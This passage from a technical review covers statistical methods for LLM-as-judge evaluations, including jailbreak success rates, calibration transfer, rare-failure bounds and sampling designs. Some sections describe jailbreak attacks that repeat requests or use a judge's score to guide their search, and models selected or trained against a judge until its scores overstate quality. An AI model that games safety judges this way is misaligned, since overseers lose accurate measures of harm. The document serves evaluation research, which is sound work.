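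A panel of judges did not solve the problem either. On responses that three of the four judges got wrong, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time, so judges that make the same mistakes can agree unanimously on a wrong verdict.

These accuracies apply to hard cases, because the earlier judge had removed most plain refusals, which any judge should get right. Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful responses. A judge that marks every refusal as safe and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall, but its flags are useless for deciding whether the attack worked. The study is strong evidence against relying on such flags, but it doesn't show that safety judges are right only half the time on all outputs.

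### The effect on attack success rates

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, so more attempts give an attack more chances to be counted as successful by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses. One of the attacks in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

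Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people called harmful. In their main example, the attack that makes the most attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

The correction works in only one direction. For a rate per response,

judged rate × precision = true rate × sensitivity

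so the corrected rate is too low whenever the judge misses anything. In the running example it is 14% × 32.1% = 4.5% instead of 5%. The gap can be much larger. In the responses that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 harmful ones, so the same correction would give 2.6% where people counted 4.6%.

Schwinn and colleagues could not estimate how many harmful responses the first judge missed, because the responses it passed had no chance of getting a human label. They explain that labelling those responses would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. But if the judge tends to miss the harmful text that one attack produces, the correction makes that attack look weaker than it is. Their evidence that false alarms inflate success rates is therefore better than their evidence about which attack is strongest.

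Multiplying by precision can also understate success per request. Suppose 22% of flags are correct and a request has ten flagged responses. The chance that at least one is truly harmful is about 92% if the judge's errors are independent, and lower if the judge repeats the same mistake. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason.

### Calibrating once and auditing each new model

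Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes a four-step method that reuses a calibration to reduce the number of labels needed, but checks it on each new model.

1. Collect expensive reference labels for a small random share of one model's responses, typically 5% to 25%.
2. Fit a curve f that predicts the reference label from the judge's score. The curve never goes down as the score rises, and its average prediction matches the average label. An optional first stage also takes the length of the response into account.
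3. Generate new responses from every model on the same prompts, score them with the judge and average the calibrated predictions.
4. Collect some reference labels for each new model, compute the residuals Y − f, and test whether their average is zero.

The last step works because a model's true score differs from its average calibrated prediction by exactly the mean residual. If the test fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a new calibration to that model's own labels or not reporting its score.

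A test of the method used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five versions of Llama: a base model, the same model with another random seed, a larger model, one with a different system prompt, and one told to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. Calibration cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved the ranking less, from 91% of pairs in the right order with the raw judge to 94% with the calibrated score that also used response length.

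Coverage of the 95% intervals depended on how they accounted for uncertainty in the fitted curve. These are the coverage ranges over eight combinations of sample size and label share.

| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Treating the curve as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Adding the curve's estimated variance | 70% to 89% |
| One-step correction, with the curve refitted in each resample | 93% to 99% |

The best version adds the average cross-fitted residual from the labelled responses, as in the one-step estimator. It then resamples the prompts with replacement 2,000 times, refits the curve each time and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates as the confidence interval. If all the labels come from the base model, the interval accounts for errors in fitting the curve but not for judge shift.

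Three of the four new models passed the residual test. The unhelpful model failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated score overstated its quality by almost a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan left this model out of the coverage figures. The 95% coverage therefore applies to cases where the calibration carries over, and an evaluator with a new model does not know in advance whether it will.

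The 0.31 may have two causes. The judge may have given the unhelpful answers higher scores than they deserved, which is judge shift. Some of those answers may also have scored lower than any in the base model's labelled sample, in a range where the fitted curve is flat and has no labelled data to support it.

The reference labels came from GPT-5, so if GPT-5 and the cheap judge overrate the same kind of answer, the residual test will not detect the error. The two models come from the same company, which makes shared preferences more likely. In a separate test on programming problems, where unit tests determined whether the code was correct, the calibration failed when GPT-4o mini judged its own code, with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006).

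Landesberg and Narayan distribute the method as free software, *CJE*, so these are the developers' own tests of their tool. In a corrected rerun of the benchmark, the documentation reports average coverage of 93.9% without response length and 95.6% with it. It also reports a test on 29,511 grades that physicians gave to medical answers. One judge's scores were 24.5 percentage points too high, and another's were 13 points too high. After calibration on 5% of the labels, the estimates were within about 2 points of the physicians' overall figure. That test used people's judgments, but it was a single replay of old data, and the documentation doesn't report its coverage.

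### Why reweighting old responses failed

In principle, a different kind of reweighting could remove judge shift. A text should get the same human label whichever model wrote it, so the evaluator could keep the old model's labelled responses and weight each one by the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that these weights, if exact, recover a calibrated judge's average loss on the new outputs. The weights must use the judge's complete input, and the old model must be able to write every text the new one can.

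Landesberg and Narayan found that this didn't work on logged responses, though they had expected it to. The weighted estimates ordered only 38% of model pairs correctly, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. For the three models that differed from the base, the weights were so uneven that the logged responses carried only as much information as an equally weighted sample less than 1% of the size.

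Response length is the main obstacle. A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If each token is on average 1.1 times as likely under the new model, a 200-token response is about 190 million times as likely. Responses typical of the new model therefore almost never appear in the old log. In a simulation with exactly known weights, the share of logged responses that looked typical of the new model fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, unless the change to the model was very small.

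The weights were also inaccurate. The copy of the base model with a different random seed should have had weights of exactly 1, but errors in the reported token probabilities cut its effective sample size to 26% of the responses.

Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80%, but the weighted scores still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. This is probably because nearly equal weights keep the weighted average close to the old model's score, whichever new model the evaluator is studying. At an effective sample of 95%, for example, the weights typically differ from 1 by only 0.23. Combining the weights with fresh responses did no better than using fresh responses alone. Since generating text is cheap, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fresh responses, and the current software no longer reweights logs.

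### What a passed audit leaves open

A mean residual that does not differ significantly from zero may still be far from zero. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the evaluator labels 50 responses from the new model, the low end of the 50 to 200 that Landesberg and Narayan advise. The standard error is 0.2/√50 = 0.028, so a test at the 5% level rejects a mean of zero only if the observed mean is more than 0.055 from zero. The table shows how often the test misses a real shift.

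| True shift | Missed with 50 labels | Missed with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89% | 71% |
| 0.04 | 71% | 19% |
| 0.06 | 44% | 1% |
| 0.08 | 19% | under 0.1% |

Testing four models at once, with a stricter threshold for each, would raise the chance of missing a shift with 50 labels from 19% to 37%. The benchmark's unhelpful model was not a demanding test of the audit, because its shift of 0.31 is easy to detect.

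Small shifts matter because the calibrated interval is narrow. Suppose its standard error is 0.01 and the true shift is 0.04. With 50 labels, the new model passes the audit 71% of the time, and when it passes, the interval contains the true score only about 2% of the time. Even if the evaluator uses the new labels to correct the score whenever the audit fails, the interval contains the true score only about 28% of the time overall.

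The same 50 labels do more good inside the estimate:

θ̂ = average of f over all the new model's responses + average of Y − f over the labelled ones

This is the one-step estimator with a predictor fitted elsewhere, so if the evaluator chose the 50 responses at random, it is right on average however much the judge has shifted. The standard error is √(0.01² + 0.028²) = 0.030, so the interval is ±0.059, three times as wide as the borrowed interval, but it doesn't require the judge to be stable. If human labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, using the 50 labels without the judge would give ±0.083, so the old calibration still helps.

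Afrin and Shihab reach a similar conclusion about calibrating a judge's stated probability that an answer is correct. They tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, with automatic rules supplying the correct labels. Their statistical test for a failed transfer detected only 13% of failures even with 1,024 labels, so they warn that passing the test does not mean a calibration is safe to reuse. Calibrating on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a calibration borrowed from another task.

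They also prove that no method can guarantee a good calibration from old labels and unlabelled new outputs alone. For example, suppose two new models' outputs look the same to the evaluator and get the same judge scores, but people would call none of the first model's outputs harmful and half of the second's. Any single estimate of the share of harmful outputs is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of the models.

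A mean residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the calibration overstates scores by 0.1 on coding prompts and understates them by 0.1 on everything else. If half of the prompts are about coding, the average score is correct. If coding grows to 80% of prompts, the average is too high by 0.06, although neither the model nor the judge has changed.

### Widening an interval for an assumed shift

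When there are no human labels for the new model, the evaluator can still state how large a shift the interval allows for. If the mean residual lies between −Δ and Δ, the interval

θ̂ ± (1.96 × standard error + Δ)

contains the true score at least 95% of the time in large samples. With a calibrated score of 0.75, a standard error of 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, it runs from 0.68 to 0.82. More judged responses would shrink the 1.96 × 0.01 but not the 0.05. In this example, an evaluator who can't rule out shifts above about 0.04 would get a narrower interval from 50 new labels.

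A difference between two models needs an allowance for each model without its own labels, because their shifts may go in opposite directions. For instance, if two unlabelled models differ by 0.06 and each needs an allowance of 0.03, the shifts could account for the whole lead.

For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the allowance applies to the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge in the running example flags 14% of a new model's responses, and that its specificity could be anywhere from 88% to 92% and its sensitivity from 80% to 100%. The harmful rate could then be anywhere from 2.3% to 8.3%, before any sampling error. Most of that range comes from the uncertainty of 2 points either way in specificity.

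Shifts measured on earlier models can suggest a value of Δ for a new model, but they can't guarantee it. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the results for the three models that passed the audit would not have predicted the fourth model's shift of 0.31. It is often more informative to report the value of Δ at which the conclusion would change. The *CJE* software does this for comparisons by calculating how large a calibration error would erase the difference between two models. It also marks a borrowed calibration as unchecked until someone audits it.

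### Selecting or training outputs against the judge

A developer or attacker can cause judge shift by using the judge's score to choose outputs. Suppose an attack repeats each request until the judge in the running example flags a response. Suppose also that the model responds harmfully half the time to 10% of requests and never to the rest, which gives the usual overall harmful response rate of 5%. The table compares estimates of how often the final response is harmful.

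| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The judge's flag | 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 112.5% |
| The old precision for flagged responses | 32% |
| True rate | 9% |

For 90% of requests, the process stops at a false alarm. For the remaining 10%, nine in ten flagged responses are truly harmful, which gives the 9%. The old precision is too high because the vulnerable requests used to supply 36% of all flags and now supply only 10%. The judge still gives the same verdict on any given text, but repeated selection has changed which texts it is given, and a calibration that ignores the request cannot account for that.

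Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a related effect on 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 choosing the best of four responses to each. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts tending to get better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Selecting by the judge's score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have. A calibration curve fitted across prompts would therefore tend to overstate the gain from selection.

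Training against a judge can go further, because it changes what the model writes. If the judge rewards confident phrasing more than people do, training makes confident phrasing more common, and the same judge score then corresponds to lower quality. Labels collected before training cover few examples of the new style, so they can't correct for it.

Schwinn and colleagues offer some evidence from attacks. One attack searches for text to add to a request, and a variant also uses a judge's score to guide the search. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored the harmful response higher in 64% of comparisons for the plain attack and 48% for the guided one. Human ratings of harm did not rise steadily as the attacks progressed. The comparison of the two versions covers one judge and one model, and the human ratings include only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the evidence is suggestive.

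An evaluator can keep one judge out of training and use it only for the final score. The model is then not trained directly against that judge, but judges often share mistakes, so a model trained to score well with one may also get undeserved high scores from another. Once all training and selection are finished, human labels on a random sample of the model's outputs can measure any remaining shift in the judge's errors.

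## Do the intervals hold for rare failures and small human samples?

Human labels on a random sample protect a score against judge shift, but only if the sample contains some failures. The intervals described so far rely on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem. When failures are rare, nearly all the variance comes from the few outputs in the sample that people label harmful. The accuracy of the approximation then depends on the number of failures in the sample rather than the number of labels.

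### One expected failure in 1,000 labels

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The judge labels 100,000 outputs, and people label a random 1,000 of them. The expected counts among all 100,000 outputs are as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

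At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 human labels contains one failure on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Only 8% of the judge's flags are correct, so it explains about 7% of the variance in the human labels. The efficient estimator's standard error is therefore 0.096 percentage points, only slightly below the 0.100 from human labels alone and nearly as large as the failure rate itself.

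The evaluator has to estimate that standard error from the same 1,000 labels. If they include no failures, the fitted chance of harm is zero for both flagged and unflagged outputs. Every influence value is then zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. PPI++ gives the same result, because human labels that are all zero have no covariance with the judge's labels, so the weight λ is zero. These intervals miss the true failure rate and make the model look safer than it is, so coverage can't exceed 63%.

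With human labels alone, the estimated variance is θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n, which is almost exactly right on average. But it is small whenever θ̂ is small, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low. The next table gives the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval for a rare failure, using human labels alone.

| Expected failures in the human sample | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 80% |
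| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 25 | 95% |

The running example in the earlier sections used 500 labels and a harmful rate of 5%, so the expected number of failures was 25. At a rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would need 25,000 random labels to expect 25 failures.

### The exact bound when no failures turn up

Suppose people label n outputs at random and find no failures. If the true rate were θ, the chance of this result would be (1 − θ)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

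1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 1,000 labels the bound is 0.3%.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to any number of failures. It is the highest failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have at least a 5% chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound is valid at every sample size. A higher true rate makes low counts less likely, so the bound can fall below the true rate only when the observed count is among a set of low counts whose total chance is under 5%. The bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

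To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 random labels without a failure. A model that fails 0.03% of the time would pass this test only 41% of the time, and one that fails 0.01% of the time would pass 74% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the labels are independent. If 3,000 labels cover ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and each prompt produces either only failures or none, the 3,000 labels carry only as much information as 300 independent ones. The bound is then 1% instead of 0.1%.

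### Labelling flagged outputs more heavily

An evaluator can find far more failures by having people label a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones. Suppose people label 500 of the 1,089 flagged outputs and 500 of the 98,911 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. The evaluator knows the labelling probabilities (46% and 0.5%), so the weighted estimate is still right on average.

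The sample now contains about 41 failures. Random labelling would take about 41,000 labels to find that many. The judge caught nearly all of these 41, so the labels provide much less information about the failures it missed. The next table separates caught and missed failures. The caught rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful and flagged (0.09% here), and the missed rate is the share that are harmful and unflagged (0.01%).

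| Human labels | Expected failures found | Standard error of the caught rate | 95% upper bound on the missed rate, if no unflagged failures turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1 | 0.091 points | 0.30% |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged | 41 | 0.014 points | 0.59% |
| 500 flagged and 3,000 unflagged | 42 | 0.014 points | 0.10% |

Labeling more flagged outputs and fewer unflagged ones makes the estimate of the caught rate much more precise, but it doubles the bound on the missed rate. To bring that bound below 0.1%, people must label about 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures. A better judge does not reduce this number. Even if the judge misses nothing, finding no failures in 500 unflagged outputs cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.5% among them.

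Assuming a minimum sensitivity for the judge avoids this limit. If the sensitivity is at least 90%, the missed rate is at most one ninth of the caught rate. The caught rate estimated from the 500 flagged labels is about 0.09%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, so the total would be at most about 0.13%.

The evaluator needs evidence from known failures to support that 90%. If the judge flags all 29 outputs in a random sample of failures, its sensitivity is at least 90% with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. But the 29 must resemble the new model's failures, and the evaluator must find them without using the judge, because a judge will seem to have perfect sensitivity on failures that it selected.

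### Small-sample intervals

Several intervals do not collapse to zero width. The table compares 95% intervals for the example when the 1,000 random labels contain no failures and the judge flags 10 of the labeled outputs.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula, human labels alone | 0% to 0% |
| PPI++ or efficient influence curve | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap, refitting the model each time | 0% to 0% |
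| Log-odds scale | undefined |
| Clopper–Pearson, human labels alone | 0% to 0.37% |
| Wilson, human labels alone | 0% to 0.38% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior, human labels alone | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| Plain PPI | −0.5% to 0.7% |
| Adjusted Rogan–Gladen | 0% to 1.3% |

(A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, so its exact upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.)

The log-odds scale that Chen and colleagues use fails when the estimated failure rate is zero, because the log odds of zero are undefined. With one failure among 1,000 human labels, an interval computed on this scale from the human labels alone runs from 0.01% to 0.7%.

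The bootstrap with refitting worked well in Landesberg and Narayan's tests on ordinary quality scores. But if the observed labels contain no failures, no resample can contain one.

Plain PPI and the adjusted Rogan–Gladen interval of Lee and colleagues keep a realistic width because both include the uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate. That uncertainty is much larger than the rate the evaluator wants to measure, so using the judge widens the interval. This matches simulations by Chen and colleagues, in which Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to cover too often when human labels were few.

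Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals for scores without a judge. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The ordinary and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all accuracies, and coverage is much worse near 0% and 100%. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 questions produce one failure on average, and coverage is about 63%.

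Bowyer and colleagues recommend two intervals whose coverage was close to the stated level. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a test based on the normal approximation would not reject, where the test computes the standard error at that rate instead of at the estimate. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, so k failures in n labels give a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the rate. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for routine use. Its extra width may be worth accepting in a safety claim, because it guarantees at least the stated coverage for every true rate, whereas the Bayesian interval's good coverage is an average over the prior.

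### A test for certifying that a model is safe enough

Some evaluators need to know whether the failure rate is below a tolerance α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that uses a small human-labelled sample and a large judged one.

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human-labelled sample.
2. Calculate the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly α. This is c₀ = αq̂₁ + (1 − α)(1 − q̂₀).
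3. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share of the other outputs than c₀ − 1.645 × SE.

The squared standard error has the same three terms as in the Rogan–Gladen interval, calculated for a failure rate of α:

SE² = c₀(1 − c₀)/(N − n) + α²q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/n₁ + (1 − α)²q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/n₀

n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled sample. The test is the Rogan–Gladen correction turned into a decision rule. If a model's true rate is α or higher, the test should certify it at most 5% of the time.

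The framework's theorem bounds the probability of a false certification by 5% plus terms of order 1/√(N − n), 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, with no stated constants. These terms come from the normal approximation and vanish only in large samples. The theorem is therefore weaker than the abstract's claim that the framework "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", which means control of false certifications at any sample size. If the human-labelled sample contains only one harmful output, 1/√n₁ is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

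The error can be large in a simple case. Suppose the tolerance and the true failure rate are both 10%, and the judge never raises a false alarm but catches only 80% of failures. People label 50 outputs, and the judge labels another 10,000. If the judge catches all of the roughly five failures in the human sample, the estimated sensitivity is 100% and its estimated variance is zero. The threshold is then about 9.5%, and the judge flags about 8% of outputs, so the test certifies the model. This happens in about 36% of repetitions.

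Feng and colleagues list rare failures and very small calibration sets among their limitations and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds. An evaluator could use these bounds to build a test that controls the error rate in finite samples. The test would certify a model only if an exact upper bound on the judge's flagged share is below the threshold calculated from exact lower bounds on sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If the chance that each of the three bounds is wrong is at most one third of 5%, the total error is at most 5%. In the example above, the judge caught all five failures, which gives a lower bound of 44% on sensitivity. The threshold therefore falls to at most 4.4%, and the test does not certify the model.

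In the experiments, false certifications stayed near or below 5%, but the samples contained many failures. The main simulation used a tolerated failure rate of 25% and 100 human labels, so a model failing at that rate produced about 25 labelled failures. Tests on two datasets of offensive comments and one of chatbot responses gave similar results. When the judge was accurate, the method had more power than a test using only human labels, but PPI-based tests usually had even more.

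In practice, the test has little power at a tolerance of 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 human labels often contains no failures, which leaves the sensitivity of the judge from the start of the section undefined. Even if the sensitivity is supplied, the test certifies a model with a 0.1% failure rate about 3% of the time and a model that never fails only about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test has more power than human labels alone. For failure rates near 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity meets this condition only if its specificity is above about 99.93%.

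### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

Another option is to use outside knowledge of the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use the maximum likelihood method for θ, q₀ and q₁ but restrict the judge's two error rates to assumed ranges, which might come from earlier calibrations or tests on a related task.

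The possible gain is large. If the ranges are so narrow that they fix the true error rates exactly, the variance of the estimate is

θ(1 − θ) / ( n × (1 + ((N − n)/n) × ρ²) )

where ρ² is again the share of the variance in the human labels that the judge explains. In the rare-failure example, this reduces the standard error from 0.096 to 0.035 points.

If the ranges exclude the true error rates, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, errors in the assumed false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) matter most. The next table shows the estimate for different assumed specificities, with the sensitivity fixed at its true 90% and both samples containing the expected numbers.

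| Assumed specificity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.0% (true) | 0.10% |
| 98.9% | 0.03% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity can double the estimated rate or remove most of it. In both cases the usual 95% interval would exclude the true rate. Measuring the specificity to within 0.1 points would require about 38,000 human labels on harmless outputs, so evaluators would usually have to assume a limit on the error that is tight enough to be useful.

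In simulations with 50 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the constrained method had a lower mean squared error than PPI++ when the assumed ranges contained the truth. When narrow ranges (δ = 0.05, in the paper's measure of width) were far off centre, its error could equal or exceed that of PPI++. Wider ranges (δ = 0.15) reduced this bias. Another version of the method calculates the ranges from the human-labelled sample. This version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on real data, and by more than 30% in some small samples when the researchers also divided the outputs into groups. It uses the same human labels twice, which the theory does not cover. These results measure the accuracy of the estimate and provide no evidence about interval coverage.

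### Better sampling and better estimation

An evaluator can use the judge's scores to choose which outputs people label, to correct the estimate afterwards, or both. In the rare-failure example, nearly all the possible gain comes from choosing which outputs to label. With 1,000 random labels, the efficient estimator reduces the mean squared error by 7% compared with human labels alone. Dividing the 1,000 labels optimally between flagged and unflagged outputs reduces it by 83%.

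The best division follows a rule known as Neyman allocation:

labels in a group ∝ size of the group × standard deviation of Y within it

For this judge, the rule assigns about 230 labels to flagged outputs and 770 to unflagged ones. Unflagged outputs get more labels because there are 91 times as many of them, even though they vary little. An evaluator who trusted the judge completely would assume that unflagged outputs do not vary at all and would label none of them.

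This design makes the estimate more accurate, but the interval is still unreliable. About 93% of samples drawn this way contain no unflagged failures, and in those samples the estimated standard error is about 0.02 points, while the true one is 0.04.

Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the two gains separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using data that people had labelled in full. The data were three sets of human preferences between chatbot responses, and judgments of whether the answers of 19 question-answering systems were supported by their cited evidence. In each test they hid three quarters of the labels and compared the resulting estimate with the average of all the human labels.

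Their reference method sorts outputs into ten groups by judge score, labels the same fraction of each group at random, and averages the human labels with each group weighted by its size. On the preference data, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without score groups. On all the datasets, adding the best possible linear correction within each group reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5%. Without the groups, a linear correction reduced the error by 6% to 38%. Grouping and correction therefore capture mostly the same information, and a correction adds little within a group because the outputs there already have similar scores.

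Unequal sampling had larger and less predictable effects. Liu and colleagues used the judge's stated uncertainty to estimate how much the human labels varied in each group. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by up to 50%, but raised it by 72% for one system. In that system's highest-scoring group, the judge was almost certain that the answers were supported, so the method cut the number of human labels from 25 to 5. But people agreed with the judge on only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

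A pilot sample can replace the judge's stated uncertainty with observed variation, but it makes the intervals less reliable. One design used a pilot to set the final allocation and combined the labels so that both the estimate and its estimated variance were right on average. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The average estimated variance was within 1% of the correct value, but the median was only 55% to 75% of it, because a few very large estimates offset many small ones. Using the correct variance instead raised coverage to between 94% and 95%. The same problem is more severe in the rare-failure example.

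Averaging the pilot and final labels together within each group did worse, with coverage of 75% to 91%. This estimate is biased because the pilot results affect how many more labels each group gets, and therefore how much weight the pilot labels have in the average. Setting the number of labels per group before labeling begins avoids this bias, but very small groups can still make the interval too narrow.

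### Labelling under a cost limit

Active labelling gives each output its own probability of receiving an expensive label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the probabilities that minimise the error for a given total cost. The optimal probability for an output is proportional to the square root of the cheap judge's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1. This applies the principle of Neyman allocation to the judge's errors.

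They also derive the best rate when every output must have the same chance of an expensive label:

π = √( (judge's cost / human's cost) × MSE / (Var(Y) − MSE) )

MSE is the mean squared difference between the judge's score and the human label. If it is about as large as Var(Y), the variance of the human labels, or larger, the formula does not apply, and the best policy is to use only human labels. In the rare-failure example, the judge's yes-or-no label has an MSE of 1.0%, ten times Var(Y). Replacing that label with a calibrated probability of harm reduces the MSE to 0.093%, just below Var(Y) at 0.100%. With this calibrated score, people should label about 11% of the outputs if a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge label.

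Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often a panel of Gemini evaluations preferred GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, using a small fine-tuned model as the cheap judge. With settings taken from comparisons between other models, the active method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points at about 40% of the cost of using only expensive labels. The gains were smaller when the settings had to come from the first 200 outputs. On the question-answering data, where people supplied the expensive labels, choosing outputs actively was only slightly better than sampling them at a fixed rate, so most of the improvement came from using the judge. Yes-or-no labels limit the benefit of active labelling because an accurate judge makes few errors to target.

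Liu and colleagues compared their score groups with two active methods on the 19 question-answering systems, at a nominal budget of 250 labels. The first method beat its own uniform-sampling version for 18 systems but beat the score groups for only 4. The second beat the score groups for 7. The first method controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs.

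*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing how many outputs to send to each combination of judges and people when the judges have different prices and the total can't exceed a budget. If the covariances between all the labels are known, no other method within the budget has a smaller worst-case error. If the covariances are estimated, the paper bounds the loss of accuracy in finite samples. An evaluator would usually estimate them from a small first batch of labels. If that batch contains no failures, every judge's estimated covariance with the human labels is zero, and the evaluator can't tell which judge is useful.

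Another way to find rare failures is to change how the model produces outputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples under conditions that make failures more common, labels 1,024 outputs, and uses them to estimate the failure rate under ordinary conditions. Labeling the same number of ordinary outputs found no failures in most of the tested cases.

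Estimates that reweighted the amplified outputs were the most accurate when amplification produced nearly all of the failures that occur in ordinary use. When it produced few of them, the estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure appeared and received a very large weight. The researchers could measure this overlap only because they already had a reference set of ordinary failures, which an auditor would not have.

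## What uncertainty does a valid interval leave out?

An interval reflects only what would change between repetitions of an evaluation. The formulas so far assume that each repetition draws fresh outputs independently and keeps the same judge, the same instructions for human raters and the same source of prompts. If the outputs are related, the interval is too narrow. If the labels or prompts differ from those the reader cares about, the interval can have exactly its stated coverage, but for a different quantity from the one the reader wants.

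### Outputs that share a prompt

Evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt. Some prompts provoke harm much more often than others, so responses to the same prompt tend to get the same label, and their influence values are correlated. The ordinary formula treats each response as new information. To correct this, the evaluator adds up the influence values within each prompt before squaring them:

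SE = (1/N) × √( Σ_prompts ( Σ φ̂ within the prompt )² )

If there are k responses to every prompt, and the influence values of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (k − 1)r )

With 10 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is √3.7, or 1.92, so the standard error nearly doubles.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this correction from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. One of Miller's examples is MGSM, a benchmark of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the answers by problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same problem. Grouping DROP's 9,622 questions by their 588 passages tripled the standard error.

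The estimand determines whether the evaluator needs the larger standard error. *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Suppose people label ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 5% of the responses are harmful, and labels for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3.

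| Calculation | Standard error | Estimand it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in responses to these prompts | 0.18 points | the rate on these 1,000 prompts |
| Ordinary formula for 10,000 outputs | 0.22 points | neither |
| Grouped by prompt | 0.42 points | the rate on new prompts of the same kind |

More responses per prompt would shrink the 0.18 towards zero, but the 0.42 could not fall below 0.38 without more prompts. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the population of questions that the set represents. It also recommends a regression that gives each question its own difficulty, which can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

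*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) samples the same safety prompts many times and treats each response as an independent trial. That is reasonable for the failure rate of a single prompt, but not for the failure rate on new prompts. Even for a single prompt, Broadwater warns that shared conditions on the provider's servers could make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

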